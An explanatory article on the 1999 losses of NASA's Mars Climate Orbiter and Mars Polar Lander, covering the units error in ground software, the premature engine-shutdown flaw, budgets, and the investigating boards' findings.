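# The 1999 losses of Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, and what NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory learned from them

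## The two missions, how they were built and who investigated them

Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander were spacecraft that NASA launched within a month of each other in the winter of 1998–99 and lost when they reached Mars. The orbiter flew too low into the Martian atmosphere on 23 September 1999 because ground software had reported the push of its thrusters in the wrong units. On 3 December the lander turned to prepare for its descent, which pointed its antenna away from Earth as planned, and NASA never heard from it again. Its engines probably shut off about 40 metres above the ground because its software had stored a false touchdown signal. The two small Deep Space 2 probes that travelled with the lander never made contact either.

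The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, a division of the California Institute of Technology, managed all of these missions for NASA. It ran the orbiter and the lander as a single project, Mars '98, with Lockheed Martin Astronautics of Denver as prime contractor.

### What the spacecraft were for

Mars '98 belonged to the Mars Surveyor Program, which NASA began in 1993 to send spacecraft to Mars every 26 months, when the planets line up for a launch. The pair's scientific focus was water. NASA's *1998 Mars Missions* (1998), the press kit for the launches, states that water once flowed on Mars and that the two spacecraft were to investigate where it is now and how the climate has changed.

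The orbiter left Cape Canaveral, Florida, on 11 December 1998. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes it as intended to be the first interplanetary weather satellite. It carried a colour camera and an infrared instrument for measuring temperature, dust and water vapour. On arrival, a 16-minute burn of the main engine would put it into a long elliptical orbit. Over the following weeks it would dip repeatedly into the upper atmosphere, where drag on its solar panel would shorten its orbital period from more than 14 hours to 2, a technique called aerobraking. This plan required the spacecraft to pass a couple of hundred kilometres above Mars after a journey of 669 million kilometres. Once in its final orbit, it would relay the lander's radio signals for three months, then observe the weather for a full Martian year (687 Earth days).

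The lander followed on 3 January 1999 and was due to reach Mars on 3 December. It was to land at about 76 degrees south, on the edge of terrain where layers of dust and ice may preserve a record of past climates. A two-metre robotic arm would dig a trench and drop soil into a small oven, which would heat it to detect water and carbon dioxide. NASA expected the lander to work for up to 90 days before the polar cold ended the mission. Mars Pathfinder had used airbags to land in 1997, but Mars Polar Lander would slow itself with twelve small rocket engines. The engines would fire in pulses, which saved the project the cost of developing a throttle valve.

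Deep Space 2 was a separate, riskier project that JPL designed and built itself for about $28 million. Its two probes, each about the size of a basketball in its protective shell, rode on the lander's cruise stage, which supplied power and propulsion on the way to Mars. They were meant to separate shortly before the lander reached the atmosphere, hit the ground at about 200 metres per second and bury their instruments up to a metre deep. Their main purpose was to test ten new technologies, and their batteries were expected to last one to three days.

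### Faster, Better, Cheaper

NASA approved these missions under a policy called Faster, Better, Cheaper. The policy dates to May 1992, when Daniel Goldin, who had led the agency for about two months, asked JPL's employees, "How can we do everything better, faster, cheaper, without compromising safety?" Goldin wanted many small missions instead of a few large ones, so that a single failure would cost less and engineers could apply what they learned from each spacecraft to the next. Ward (2010), in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited*, counts 16 missions launched under the policy in the eight years that followed.

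In early 2000, a review team under Thomas Young, who had retired from Lockheed Martin, looked for an established definition of the policy and could not find one, so it wrote its own in NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000). Under this definition, a project may take risks with new technology or for valuable science, but it may not save money by dropping proven engineering practice. Mars '98 had no such definition to work from because NASA had left project managers to interpret the policy themselves.

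The policy also increased JPL's workload. JPL had historically run one to four flight projects in a given year, but within three years it was running 10 to 15 at once. NASA meanwhile moved from "oversight" of its contractors to "insight", which in practice meant far fewer people to monitor each contract, as NASA (2000) acknowledged in a report on its own project management.

Tony Spear, who had managed Pathfinder, the policy's best-known success, reviewed the policy at Goldin's request from July 1999 to February 2000. In *NASA FBC Task Final Report*, Spear (2000) warmly supported it and reported that none of the hundreds of people interviewed wanted to return to the earlier approach. But he also concluded that NASA had set cost limits too tight on some second-generation missions, while funding fluctuated and requirements grew. He listed Pathfinder and Mars Global Surveyor, an orbiter launched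 in 1996, as examples of missions whose ambitions had fitted their budgets, but did not include Mars '98.

### Who did what

Lockheed Martin designed and built both Mars '98 spacecraft, led their assembly and testing, and supported the launches. JPL kept overall management, mission design, navigation design and systems engineering.

At launch, the development project handed both spacecraft to a separate organisation, the Mars Surveyor Operations Project, which the program had set up in 1996 to fly all of its missions. JPL chose this arrangement to save money. It meant that the manager who had overseen building the spacecraft was no longer responsible for them after launch. Very few JPL people moved with the orbiter, and the Stephenson board, NASA's own inquiry into its loss, noted that JPL had never before handed a mission to a shared operations team with so few of its developers. That team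 was soon flying four spacecraft at once: the two from Mars '98, Mars Global Surveyor and a comet mission called Stardust. Mars Global Surveyor took more of the team's time than planned because a damaged solar panel had delayed its aerobraking.

The work remained split during flight. Lockheed Martin's engineers in Denver monitored the health of the spacecraft and sent commands, while JPL's navigators in Pasadena worked out where the spacecraft were and where they were heading. The navigators needed data from Denver to do this. Such exchanges depend on an interface specification, a document that sets the format and units of data passed between two programs or teams.

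### Money and people

Mars Global Surveyor cost about $250 million to develop, a figure that includes the estimated value of instruments and equipment inherited from Mars Observer, a spacecraft lost in 1993. Pathfinder cost about $200 million. The two Mars '98 spacecraft together cost about $190 million. These figures, from NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), are all in 1999 dollars and leave out launch and flight operations. The Young team also broke down the two closest totals:

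| Development cost, in millions of 1999 dollars | Pathfinder | Mars '98 (orbiter and lander) |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 11 | 5 |
| Mission engineering and preparation for operations | 10 | 6 |
| Flight system | 134 | 133 |
| Science and instruments | 14 | 37 |
| Rover | 25 | none |
| Other | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 196 | 188 |

Mars '98 had to build two spacecraft for what Pathfinder had spent on one, and carry about three times as much science. Its combined budget for management and mission engineering, which pays for the people who look for mistakes across the whole project, was $11 million, compared with Pathfinder's $21 million.

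The Young team judged that Mars '98 was underfunded by at least 30 percent, even after allowing for the savings from developing and operating two spacecraft together. That implies a proper budget of about $270 million if the 30 percent is measured against what the work needed, or about $245 million if it is measured against what the project received. Both figures are rough estimates based on a comparison with Pathfinder. There is little doubt about the actual cost, since NASA had published a development figure of $193.1 million before either launch. The team gave several reasons for the shortfall, including an aggressively low bid from Lockheed Martin.

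JPL kept its own team small because the budget was tight. About ten technical and management people at the laboratory oversaw the development project, with help from specialists the project chose and from part-time consultants. Lockheed Martin's managers supervised the daily work. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) says this arrangement departed from the laboratory's earlier practice and left its senior technical managers with essentially no view into the project.

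According to Lockheed Martin's records, much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few people worked 80. (The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* gave the impression that 80 hours or more was the norm.) Many key technical areas each depended on a single person. None of those people left during development, but JPL's review board judged that the project still suffered because they had too few colleagues to check their work and too little time to think through the side effects of daily decisions.

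### How engineers look for mistakes

Three kinds of check recur throughout the investigations, and all of them take people and time.

Requirements flow-down means carrying system-level requirements into the specifications that programmers and testers work from. For example, if a train must stop within 800 metres, the brake supplier needs a minimum braking force and the programmers need a maximum delay before the brakes engage. A requirement omitted from these specifications is hard to recover, because people build and test what their own document contains.

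Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it does what the mission needs. A hospital lift that raises its specified load passes verification but fails validation if a bed doesn't fit through the door.

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and works back through everything that could cause it. For a fire alarm that stays silent, the first branches might be a dead battery, a blocked smoke sensor and a broken siren, each with its own causes below it. The exercise is most useful early, while there is still time to test the branches. When the Stephenson board met at JPL in October 1999, Mars Climate Orbiter was already lost and Mars Polar Lander was six weeks from Mars. The board saw no fault tree analysis for either Mars '98 spacecraft.

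### The inquiries

JPL began investigating the orbiter's loss at once. Its *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, released on 30 September 1999, announced the confusion of units and said that two committees were already at work. NASA then appointed its own board under Arthur Stephenson, director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The board's first task was to identify anything in the orbiter's loss that might also threaten the lander, and to report before the lander arrived.

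As further precautions that autumn, JPL assembled more than 50 senior engineers to draw up a fault tree for the landing and appointed a "Red Team" to review their work and check that the project had dealt with every relevant recommendation. After the lander failed as well, the inquiries widened to include the organisations behind the spacecraft.

| Inquiry | Began | Reported | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|
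| JPL peer review team | September 1999 | First findings 30 September 1999 | Cause of the orbiter's loss |
| JPL special review board on the orbiter | September 1999 | 11 November 1999 | Cause of the orbiter's loss, with recommendations |
| Stephenson board (NASA) | 15 October 1999 | 10 November 1999 and 13 March 2000 | First the orbiter's loss and its lessons for the lander; from January 2000, lessons from other NASA projects too |
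| Casani board (JPL) | 16 December 1999 | 22 March 2000 | Possible causes of the loss of Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2, and how to make later landings succeed |
| Young team (NASA) | 7 January 2000 | 14 March 2000 | Comparison of six recent missions, and relations between NASA, JPL, Caltech and industry |

John Casani, a veteran JPL engineer, chaired both of the laboratory's special review boards; here "Casani board" means the second, on the lander and the probes. Goldin had commissioned Spear's study of Faster, Better, Cheaper before either spacecraft was lost, and it ran alongside these inquiries. *Enhancing Mission Success*, NASA's later response, groups it with the Stephenson and Young reports among those released in March 2000. In April, the House science committee held a hearing on the findings and invited Young and Casani to testify (AIP, *House Science Committee Holds Hearing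 on Mars Missions*, 2000).

The investigations were less separate than the number of reports suggests. Eight of the fifteen members of the Casani board were serving or retired JPL staff, and another had retired from Lockheed Martin. No one from JPL sat on the Stephenson board, but its consultants included Lockheed Martin's vice-president for product assurance. The Young team was responsible for overseeing the Casani board and also used Casani as a consultant. Robert Sackheim, a propulsion specialist at Marshall, served on both the Stephenson and Casani boards and advised the Young team. The overlap gave the later inquiries people who already knew the hardware, but it also makes agreement among the reports weaker confirmation than agreement among unconnected investigators would be.

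## Mars Climate Orbiter: what the tracking data and ground software showed

Investigators had plenty of evidence after the orbiter's loss. The spacecraft had worked normally until it passed behind Mars, JPL held nine months of tracking data, and engineers could still examine the ground software. On 27 September 1999, four days after the loss, JPL's navigators asked the spacecraft engineers about discrepancies in the figures for small changes in the orbiter's velocity. The units error was discovered two days later.

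### From a thruster firing to a wrong trajectory

The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the spacecraft turns in the other. The slight pressure of sunlight on the orbiter's solar panel kept twisting the spacecraft, and the wheels countered the twist by spinning faster. Before they reached their limit, small thrusters fired to hold the spacecraft steady while the wheels slowed down. Engineers call this a desaturation event.

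The thrusters could not produce a pure twist from where they were mounted, so each firing also nudged the whole spacecraft off its path. To predict that path, the navigators needed the impulse of each firing, which is the force multiplied by the time it acts. The figure reached them in four steps:

1. The orbiter fired its thrusters and sent data about the firing to Earth.
2. A ground program called SM_FORCES, short for "small forces", combined the firing times with the manufacturer's figures for thruster performance.
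3. The program wrote the impulse to a data file. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program produced pound-force-seconds.
4. JPL's navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds and calculated how much each firing had changed the orbiter's velocity.

One pound of force equals about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated every push by that factor, according to the first of two reports by NASA's Stephenson board.

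An invented firing shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the thrusters deliver 1 pound-force-second, or 4.45 newton-seconds, to a spacecraft of 629 kg, the orbiter's mass at launch. Dividing impulse by mass gives the change in speed:

- True change: 4.45 ÷ 629 = 0.0071 metres per second, or 7.1 mm/s
- Change as the navigation software read it: 1 ÷ 629 = 0.0016 metres per second, or 1.6 mm/s

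Over 100 days of coasting, even a difference of 5.5 mm/s would carry the orbiter about 47 km from its predicted position. This estimate leaves out gravity and any later correction.

### Why the errors added up

The thrusters also fired far more often than the navigators expected. Mars Global Surveyor, the spacecraft they knew best, had solar panels on both sides, so the pressure of sunlight on one largely balanced the pressure on the other. The orbiter had a single panel on one side. Its designers had planned to turn the spacecraft 180 degrees every day, in what engineers nicknamed "barbecue" mode, so that sunlight would twist it first one way and then the other. The project dropped the daily turn after concluding from later studies that the wheels and thrusters could counter the twisting without it.

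Nobody told the navigators about the decision. Desaturation events occurred 10 to 14 times as often as they had expected, and because the twist now kept the same direction, the errors in the thruster data did not average out. The decision may have been sound for controlling the spacecraft's orientation, but it made navigation less accurate, and the project had no systems engineer in operations whose job was to notice this.

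### Why tracking did not expose the error

Navigators track a spacecraft between planets by modelling the forces acting on it, predicting what the radio tracking should show, and adjusting the model until the predictions fit the data. One of their main measurements is the Doppler shift, the change in a radio signal's frequency as its source moves towards or away from the receiver. Doppler tracking from Earth measures the spacecraft's speed along the line of sight but barely detects sideways motion.

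Most of the push from the orbiter's desaturation events was perpendicular to both the line of sight from Earth and the flight path, in the direction that changed how closely the orbiter would pass Mars. The tracking data therefore gave the navigators little information about the component of the push they most needed to know.

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the thruster files because the files contained format errors and wrong specifications for the spacecraft's orientation. Lockheed Martin emailed them about desaturation events instead, and they estimated the effects from the timing. Usable files arrived in April 1999. Within a week, the navigators could see that the files understated the effect of the firings, but the delay had left them months less to investigate.

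As the orbiter neared Mars, the navigators computed its path from Doppler data, from range data (the distance to the spacecraft), and from both together. The Doppler-only solutions consistently put the orbiter closer to the planet than the others did. The team never resolved the disagreement, and it had no independent way to do so because all of its data came from Earth-based tracking of a single spacecraft. For the lander, JPL planned to compare signals with those of a spacecraft already orbiting Mars, but according to the board's second report, this technique was not yet in operation when Mars Climate Orbiter arrived.

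### The last eight days

JPL had planned four trajectory correction maneuvers, engine firings to adjust the orbiter's path to Mars. The fourth, on 15 September, was meant to put the first periapsis, the orbiter's closest point to Mars, at an altitude of 226 km. Estimates of that altitude then fell as the orbiter approached.

| Time | Altitude of first periapsis | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
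| Before the fourth maneuver | 226 km | Target |
| Week before arrival | 150–170 km | Navigators' estimates from tracking |
| About one hour before the engine burn | As low as 110 km | Tracking that included the strong pull of Mars |
| After the loss | 57 km | Reconstruction with corrected thruster data |
| For comparison | 80 km | Lowest altitude the project considered survivable |

Most of this decline reflects better estimates of a path that was already too low. As the orbiter neared Mars, the planet's gravity changed its speed enough for Doppler tracking to show how close it would pass. The engine started on schedule at 09:00:46 UTC on 23 September. Controllers lost the signal at 09:04:52, when the orbiter went behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and never regained it. The Stephenson board left open whether the spacecraft broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it and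 went back into orbit around the Sun.

The project had kept a fifth correction maneuver in reserve for this kind of trouble. SpaceDaily's *Was Danger To Mars Probe Ignored* (1999), which relied on the trade magazine Aviation Week and on an anonymous engineer with contacts at JPL, dates the decision not to use it to 19 September. By this account, managers considered raising the flyby by 40 km but worried that an extra maneuver might trigger safe mode, a protective state in which a spacecraft suspends normal operations. They were also reluctant to act on uncertain navigation data. The altitude estimates then appeared to settle well above any dangerous level, with a stated uncertainty of about 10 km.

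That stated uncertainty should have attracted more suspicion. The navigators had expected the maneuver to come within about 10 km of its target, but the latest estimates were 56 to 76 km below it. SpaceDaily's anonymous source concluded that the team had assumed its usual accuracy instead of deriving it from the tracking data. This is an outsider's inference, although the board also found that the project's statistical analysis of possible trajectories was inadequate.

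The board's account of the fifth maneuver mentions a spoken request for it shortly before the arrival sequence began, which may or may not have been part of the same discussion. The team could not grant the request because nobody had completed the analysis, tests and procedures for the maneuver or set criteria for when to use it. The commands already running on board also left no time to send new ones, carry them out and check the result. A changed orbit might have delayed aerobraking past the date when the lander needed the orbiter as a relay. The project did not fully involve its own Mars scientists in the decision.

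The maneuver might not have saved the mission. It would have raised the orbiter 40 km, from its true altitude of 57 km to about 97 km. This is above the board's limit of 80 km, but Aviation Week gave the limit as 85 to 98 km, and by that measure the orbiter would barely have survived. A safe correction had to be larger, and the team had no reason to choose a larger one while it believed the spacecraft was heading for 150 km or more.

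The two accounts also differ about the final hours. According to Aviation Week, enough data had arrived six to eight hours before the burn to reveal the fatal altitude of 57 km, but processing and a shift change delayed the result. In the board's chronology, the data processed an hour before arrival gave a figure as low as 110 km, and 57 km emerged only later, after analysts had corrected the thruster data. Whichever account is right, it was too late to save the orbiter by the last hour. The board's version deserves more weight here because its navigation specialists questioned JPL's navigators directly and had five more weeks to study the evidence.

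### Checks that could have caught it

The orbiter's onboard software correctly calculated the velocity change from each desaturation event, in metric units, and transmitted the result to Earth. The navigators did not learn of these figures until long after launch. The board judged that an early comparison of the figures with the tracking data might have exposed the error.

The navigators knew little about the spacecraft because they had joined shortly before launch, had taken no part in the design reviews or in testing the ground software, and assumed that the orbiter closely resembled Mars Global Surveyor. JPL had also navigated spacecraft between planets successfully for 30 years, and the board found a widespread belief that "Orbiting Mars is routine."

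When the thruster data looked wrong, the team discussed the problem by email. JPL had a formal procedure for such cases, the Incident, Surprise, Anomaly report, which would have logged the discrepancy as an item that someone had to close. Some team members did not understand the procedure's purpose. The board later found that nobody had filed a report on the anomalies affecting the thruster data.

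Testing before launch could have caught the error much more easily. An end-to-end test would have sent a firing of known strength through SM_FORCES, the data file and the navigation software, then compared the result with the known answer, where a discrepancy of a factor of 4.45 would have been hard to miss. The board wrote that such testing "did not appear to be accomplished", and it could not establish whether anyone had independently verified the program. The developers had an interface specification but did not use it properly. The project had also not identified the program as critical to the mission, and doing so would have brought closer review.

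The months of trouble with the files were a reason to test again. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson compares the orbiter's loss with four other spacecraft accidents and finds a common tendency to discount evidence of flawed software. She points out that the orbiter team kept relying on the supposedly repaired program without extra manual checks or an alternative calculation.

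### What managers knew

The Stephenson board blamed much of the breakdown on poor communication. In its view, the navigators did not convey their concerns effectively to the spacecraft team or to management, and the spacecraft team did not understand the concerns it did hear. James Oberg, a journalist and former spaceflight engineer, placed more of the responsibility on managers. Oberg (1999), in *Why the Mars probe [accident investigation]* used unofficial sources and independent experts to argue that overconfident and careless managers had missed opportunities to prevent the loss.

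Oberg (2000) made the charge more specific the following year in *Houston, we have a problem*, writing that managers did not take the navigators' worries seriously and assumed that all was well unless somebody could prove otherwise. Afterwards, they blamed the navigators for failing to document their concerns. Oberg compared this with the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers asked worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

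According to rumours at JPL, the head of the navigation team had personally warned Thomas Gavin, a senior manager responsible for the Mars program, that the orbiter needed a change of course. "That never happened," Gavin told ABC News, in remarks that SpaceDaily reprinted. He added that he would have called a meeting at once if he had been warned. The navigation chief declined to comment, saying he was under orders not to speak to the press.

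The evidence does not establish who told what to whom, but the competing accounts differ less than they seem to. If managers did weigh the fifth maneuver on 19 September, they knew that the estimates had dropped well below the target. They could still have believed that the orbiter was safe, because every estimate was then above the survivable limit. Oberg's criticism of the burden of proof holds even if no one ignored a dramatic warning. Uncertainty about the path was treated as a reason to leave the spacecraft alone, when it could equally have been a reason to move it farther from Mars. The board's second report came somewhat closer to his view by faulting project leaders for not encouraging staff to raise problems.

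Oberg is less reliable on the technical details. His later account in The Space Review's *The dark side of space disaster theories* says the thruster data were wrong by a factor of "about three" and the orbiter was a few hundred kilometres too low, whereas the board's figures are 4.45 and about 170 km.

### The dispute over the root cause

The board named one root cause: the failure to use metric units in the code of SM_FORCES. It then listed eight contributing causes:

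1. The mismodelling of the spacecraft's velocity changes went undetected.
2. The navigation team was unfamiliar with the spacecraft.
3. The team did not perform the fifth correction maneuver.
4. Systems engineering did not adequately manage the transition from development to operations.
5. Parts of the project communicated poorly with one another.
6. The navigation team had too few people.
7. Training was inadequate.
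8. Verification and validation did not adequately cover the ground software.

Senior NASA officials had already described the loss differently. When JPL announced its preliminary findings, Edward Weiler, the head of space science, said, "The problem here was not the error," and blamed systems engineering and the checks that should have detected it. Carl Pilcher, who directed NASA's solar system science, made the same argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* and declined to call the loss a failure of Lockheed Martin. Gavin accepted both that the error was the cause and that JPL's failure to detect it during the flight had led to the loss.

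These officials and the board agreed about the facts. The board wrote that mistakes occur on all spacecraft projects and that a project's processes usually catch them, and Weiler signed its report as an approving official. They differed largely because of how NASA's draft rules for investigations defined a root cause, which was the first action or omission in the chain of events that policy, procedure or individual compliance could have controlled. The faulty code came before the missed warnings and the maneuver the team had not prepared for, so it counted as the root cause.

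Applied strictly, though, the same definition could also cover an earlier cause. The board found that the programmers needed more training in software development and in following the interface specification. This lack of training preceded the code, and policy could have controlled it. The board's second report called the development team's inexperience a key factor in the root cause. NASA's rules allowed the board to class training as a contributing cause, because they defined a contributing cause partly as something that led to the root cause. But the two definitions then overlap, and investigators have to judge how far back to trace the root cause.

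Johnson (2001), in *The Detection, Reduction and Mitigation of Failure in Safety-Critical Systems*, uses the two Mars losses as case studies in how to analyse causes. He calls something a causal factor if the incident would not have happened without it. The units error meets this definition, and the absence of an end-to-end test probably does too, because a competent test would have revealed the error before launch. Johnson warns that picking a single main cause from several such factors can be difficult, and he keeps the term "root cause" for conditions that could also endanger future systems.

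By that standard, Weiler had the better argument, because working checks would protect the next spacecraft from many more mistakes than correcting SM_FORCES would. The board's narrower label was still useful in November 1999, when the lander was less than a month from Mars. It led directly to recommendations that the project verify its units throughout and audit all data passing between JPL and Lockheed Martin. Saying only that the checks had failed, which is true of almost any preventable accident, would not have helped the lander's team decide where to look.

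NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for safety training, calls the units error the "proximate cause" and lists the failures of testing, preparation and communication as "underlying issues". This fits the evidence better than NASA's earlier list of one root cause and eight contributing causes, because it separates the mistake from the conditions that left it uncorrected for nine months.

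Leveson puts the board's "root" in quotation marks and objects that several of the accident reports she studied attributed accidents to software errors without investigating in depth why the developers had made them. The Stephenson board's first report is open to that criticism. It establishes that SM_FORCES used the wrong units and that its developers lacked training, but it does not explain how pounds got into the program despite a written requirement for newton-seconds.

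## Mars Polar Lander: what ground tests and code showed without flight data

Investigators had no data from the lander's descent. The spacecraft's signal stopped at 12:02 p.m. Pacific time, 12 minutes before it was due to touch down and 36 minutes before it was due to start transmitting again. The project had decided to do without telemetry during the descent, so the spacecraft could send nothing in between. The Casani board therefore had to work from design documents, test records, interviews, the flight code and new ground tests. With so little evidence, nobody expected the board to find a probable cause.

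The project had left out descent telemetry to save money, under a rule that it would pay only for things that directly helped the spacecraft land safely. Senior managers at JPL and NASA headquarters agreed. In JPL's report, the board accepted this reasoning for a single project but rejected it for a continuing series of Mars missions, because an unexplained loss puts the next lander at risk. In its summary for NASA, the Young team called the omission "a major mistake".

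### How a false signal could stop the engines

The lander had to shut off its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching down, or it might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the first leg to register contact would trigger the shutdown. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. To filter out stray signals, it accepted a touchdown only after two consecutive positive readings from the same leg.

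The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The jolt could make a sensor briefly register contact. The board's technical findings, in JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, trace how the software would have handled such a signal:

| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored touchdown flag | Sensor health | Shutdown allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
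| Monitoring starts | No contact | False | Good | No |
| Legs unfold at about 1,500 m | Contact, twice in a row | True | Good | No |
| Legs settle | No contact | True | Good | No |
| Radar detects 40 m | No contact | True | Good | Yes, so the engines stop |

The health check at 40 metres was meant to catch a broken sensor. Any sensor that registered contact at that height had to be faulty, so the software would ignore it from then on. But a sensor that gave a false signal when the legs unfolded would have recovered about a minute before the check and passed it, and the software never cleared the flag that the false signal had set.

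Lockheed Martin corrected the fault in a similar lander, planned for launch in 2001, by adding one line. In simplified form, the software repeats these steps for each leg every 10 milliseconds:

```
previous = current
current = sensor reading
touchdown = false        <- the added line
if previous and current both show contact: touchdown = true
if touchdown and sensor healthy and shutdown allowed: stop engines
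```

With the extra line of code, the flag depends only on the latest two readings, so a false signal at 1,500 metres has no effect at 40 metres.

Without it, the lander would have fallen the last 40 metres. It should have been descending at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped, and Martian gravity would have added about 3.7 metres per second every second. Ignoring the drag of the thin air, the impact speed is:

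√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

The fall would have taken a little over two seconds. The planned landing speed was 2.4 metres per second, so the legs would have had to absorb about 80 times the expected energy.

### Which signals would trip the logic

Whether a false signal set the flag depended on how long it lasted and, in some cases, when it began. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could not cover two readings, while one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those limits, a signal of *d* milliseconds that began at a random moment relative to the readings had a (*d* − 10) ÷ 10 chance of covering two of them.

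Tests on a development model and on the lander's own legs had produced false signals averaging 5 to 33 milliseconds. Engineers doubted that the model, after so many deployments, still represented the real legs, which would be unfolding for only the third time at Mars. So after the loss, they put a 2001 lander in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures and deployed all three legs twice. The last column below gives the formula's results for their measurements.

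| Test | Leg position | Length of false signal | Chance of setting the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | 12 ms | 20% |
| First | 120° | 26.5 ms | Certain |
| First | 240° | 7.3 ms | None |
| Second | 0° | 16 ms | 60% |
| Second | 120° | 12 ms | 20% |
| Second | 240° | 25 ms | Certain |

A signal from one leg was enough to stop the engines, so both deployments would have destroyed the lander. The board also counted the 16-millisecond signal as a certain trigger, which contradicts its own rule about timing. This error doesn't change the conclusion, because the same test also produced a 25-millisecond signal.

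Two deployments are a small sample, but the board also based its confidence on the earlier tests, most of which had produced false signals long enough to cause a shutdown. Six had produced no false signal, though the board had reason to suspect a problem with the sensor or the leg in those tests. Even if those six results were sound, the lander would have survived only if none of its three legs had set the flag during the descent.

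### How the flaw escaped detection

The system requirements contained a rule that might have prevented the error. A change document from September 1996 required the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, because sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on other missions. The next sentence barred the software from using the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, later raised to 40. This rule was meant to guard against failed sensors and brief false signals, but the document did not mention either danger.

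The software specification included the instruction to start reading early but left out the altitude rule. This failure of requirements flow-down affected testing as well as programming, because the testers worked from the same specification. Nobody tested the altitude rule on the software alone or on the complete spacecraft.

Copying the missing sentence might not have been enough. The programmers did prevent the engines from shutting down above 40 metres, and they could have thought this satisfied a rule about when to "use" the data. A requirement that described the false signals would have been much harder to misread. The board concluded that a routine test of such a requirement would have caught the flaw, and that a test of the altitude rule could have caught it too.

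A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 revealed the signals. Two weeks later, the software team held a walkthrough of the touchdown code, a meeting at which colleagues examine a program step by step. The engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the walkthroughs. The board suspected that the mechanical designers had not passed on their results in time. The project's staff were overworked and had little opportunity to share what they knew. The board added that a systems engineer who did hear about the signals might have assumed that the altitude rule already dealt with them.

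The flaw was also hard to see in the code. In *Error Checking*, a columnist for the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's rewrote the logic and needed a long session with pencil and paper to confirm the flaw, even with the board's explanation. The board recommended that future walkthroughs use logic diagrams, which the Mars '98 team had not used.

A test of the whole spacecraft on 4 June 1998 came closer to exposing the error. Technicians deployed the legs with the touchdown software running, then pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing. The software registered nothing because a mistake in a wiring drawing had left the sensors wrongly connected. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads again, and the software detected a touchdown. They did not repeat the leg deployment, the step that could have produced the false signal.

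Another test gave the engineers misplaced confidence. They simulated a sensor permanently stuck on. The software correctly marked it as faulty, ignored it and shut down the engines when another leg touched the ground. They never tried a sensor that came on briefly and then recovered.

A test of the 2001 lander revealed the flaw by accident after the loss. An engineer pressed the button for simulating touchdown too early, noticed the mistake and let go. The press had lasted long enough to set the flag, and the simulated engines shut down prematurely later in the test. Lockheed Martin investigated and presented the problem to the board's review teams in Denver.

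### The reviews before landing

JPL had come close to finding the same problem before the lander arrived. Its 50-odd engineers working on a fault tree for the landing had included a premature touchdown signal, but Lockheed Martin's account of how it had designed and tested the software satisfied them. The Red Team presented its final report on 23 November, and the engineers issued theirs on 1 December, two days before the landing.

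The fault tree had identified the right danger, but the engineers relied on a description of what the software was supposed to do instead of testing it with a simulated signal. A signal lasting a fraction of a second would have shown what the software actually did. Even if they had run that test, the project would have had weeks at most to write, check and transmit a correction.

Using its fault tree, the board found another error in the software that was supposed to switch to a backup radio receiver if the lander stopped receiving commands. After landing, the software would start its countdown to the switch only once a command had arrived. If the main receiver had failed during the descent, the countdown would never have begun. Even if it had begun, a badly chosen setting would have kept it from finishing, because it lasted 24 hours but restarted whenever the lander woke from sleep, and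 the lander never stayed awake that long. Testers had missed the first error because they always sent commands after a simulated landing.

This error probably did not cause the loss, because it mattered only if a receiver failed, and even then a separate set of stored commands would usually have made the switch a few days later. But it shows that the touchdown flaw was not an isolated lapse, since in both cases the tests omitted the one sequence of events that would have exposed the problem.

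### How strong the conclusion is

The board considered 33 ways in which the lander could have failed. It rated 7 as plausible, 24 as "plausible but unsupported" and 2 as implausible. These ratings do not measure probability. A failure generally counted as plausible if the design or testing was weak and the relevant function had not been exercised during the flight to Mars. The seven plausible failures, in the order they would have occurred, were:

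| Failure | Stage | The board's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heat shield burns through after a micrometeoroid strike | Entry | Low probability, though the modelling is uncertain |
| Loss of control from the lander's motion and vibration | Powered descent | Simplified models may have overstated the safety margin |
| Loss of control from an off-centre load of propellant | Powered descent | Low margins, checked mainly by analysis |
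| Premature engine shutdown | 40 m | The code and the leg tests |
| Ground too difficult for the lander and both probes | Touchdown | Unknown local slopes and surface texture |
| Landing site unsurvivable for the lander | Touchdown | Part of a steep crater covered 5–10% of the target area |
| Parachute or rear shell lands on the lander | After touchdown | About a 1% chance of landing close enough |

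The board named engine shutdown as the most probable cause of the loss and wrote that there was "little doubt" about it, while acknowledging that no flight data supported the finding. The Young team was more careful, calling shutdown "almost certain" if the lander reached the engine-powered part of its descent.

That condition matters because the leg tests don't show whether the lander got that far. They do make the last three failures in the table much less likely as explanations, since a lander whose engines had stopped at 40 metres would have crashed anyway. The serious alternative explanations are the failures that could have happened earlier.

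One possible cause of the loss has some support from the flight. During the last course correction, six and a half hours before entry, the temperature of a propellant line fell from 13°C to 4.6°C, about 3 degrees above the propellant's freezing point. The propellant may have been colder still near the tank outlet, where there was no sensor. If some of it froze, the two tanks could have drained unevenly and pushed the lander off balance. The board judged partial freezing on its own to be unsupported, but found that inadequate testing had left the temperature predictions unproven.

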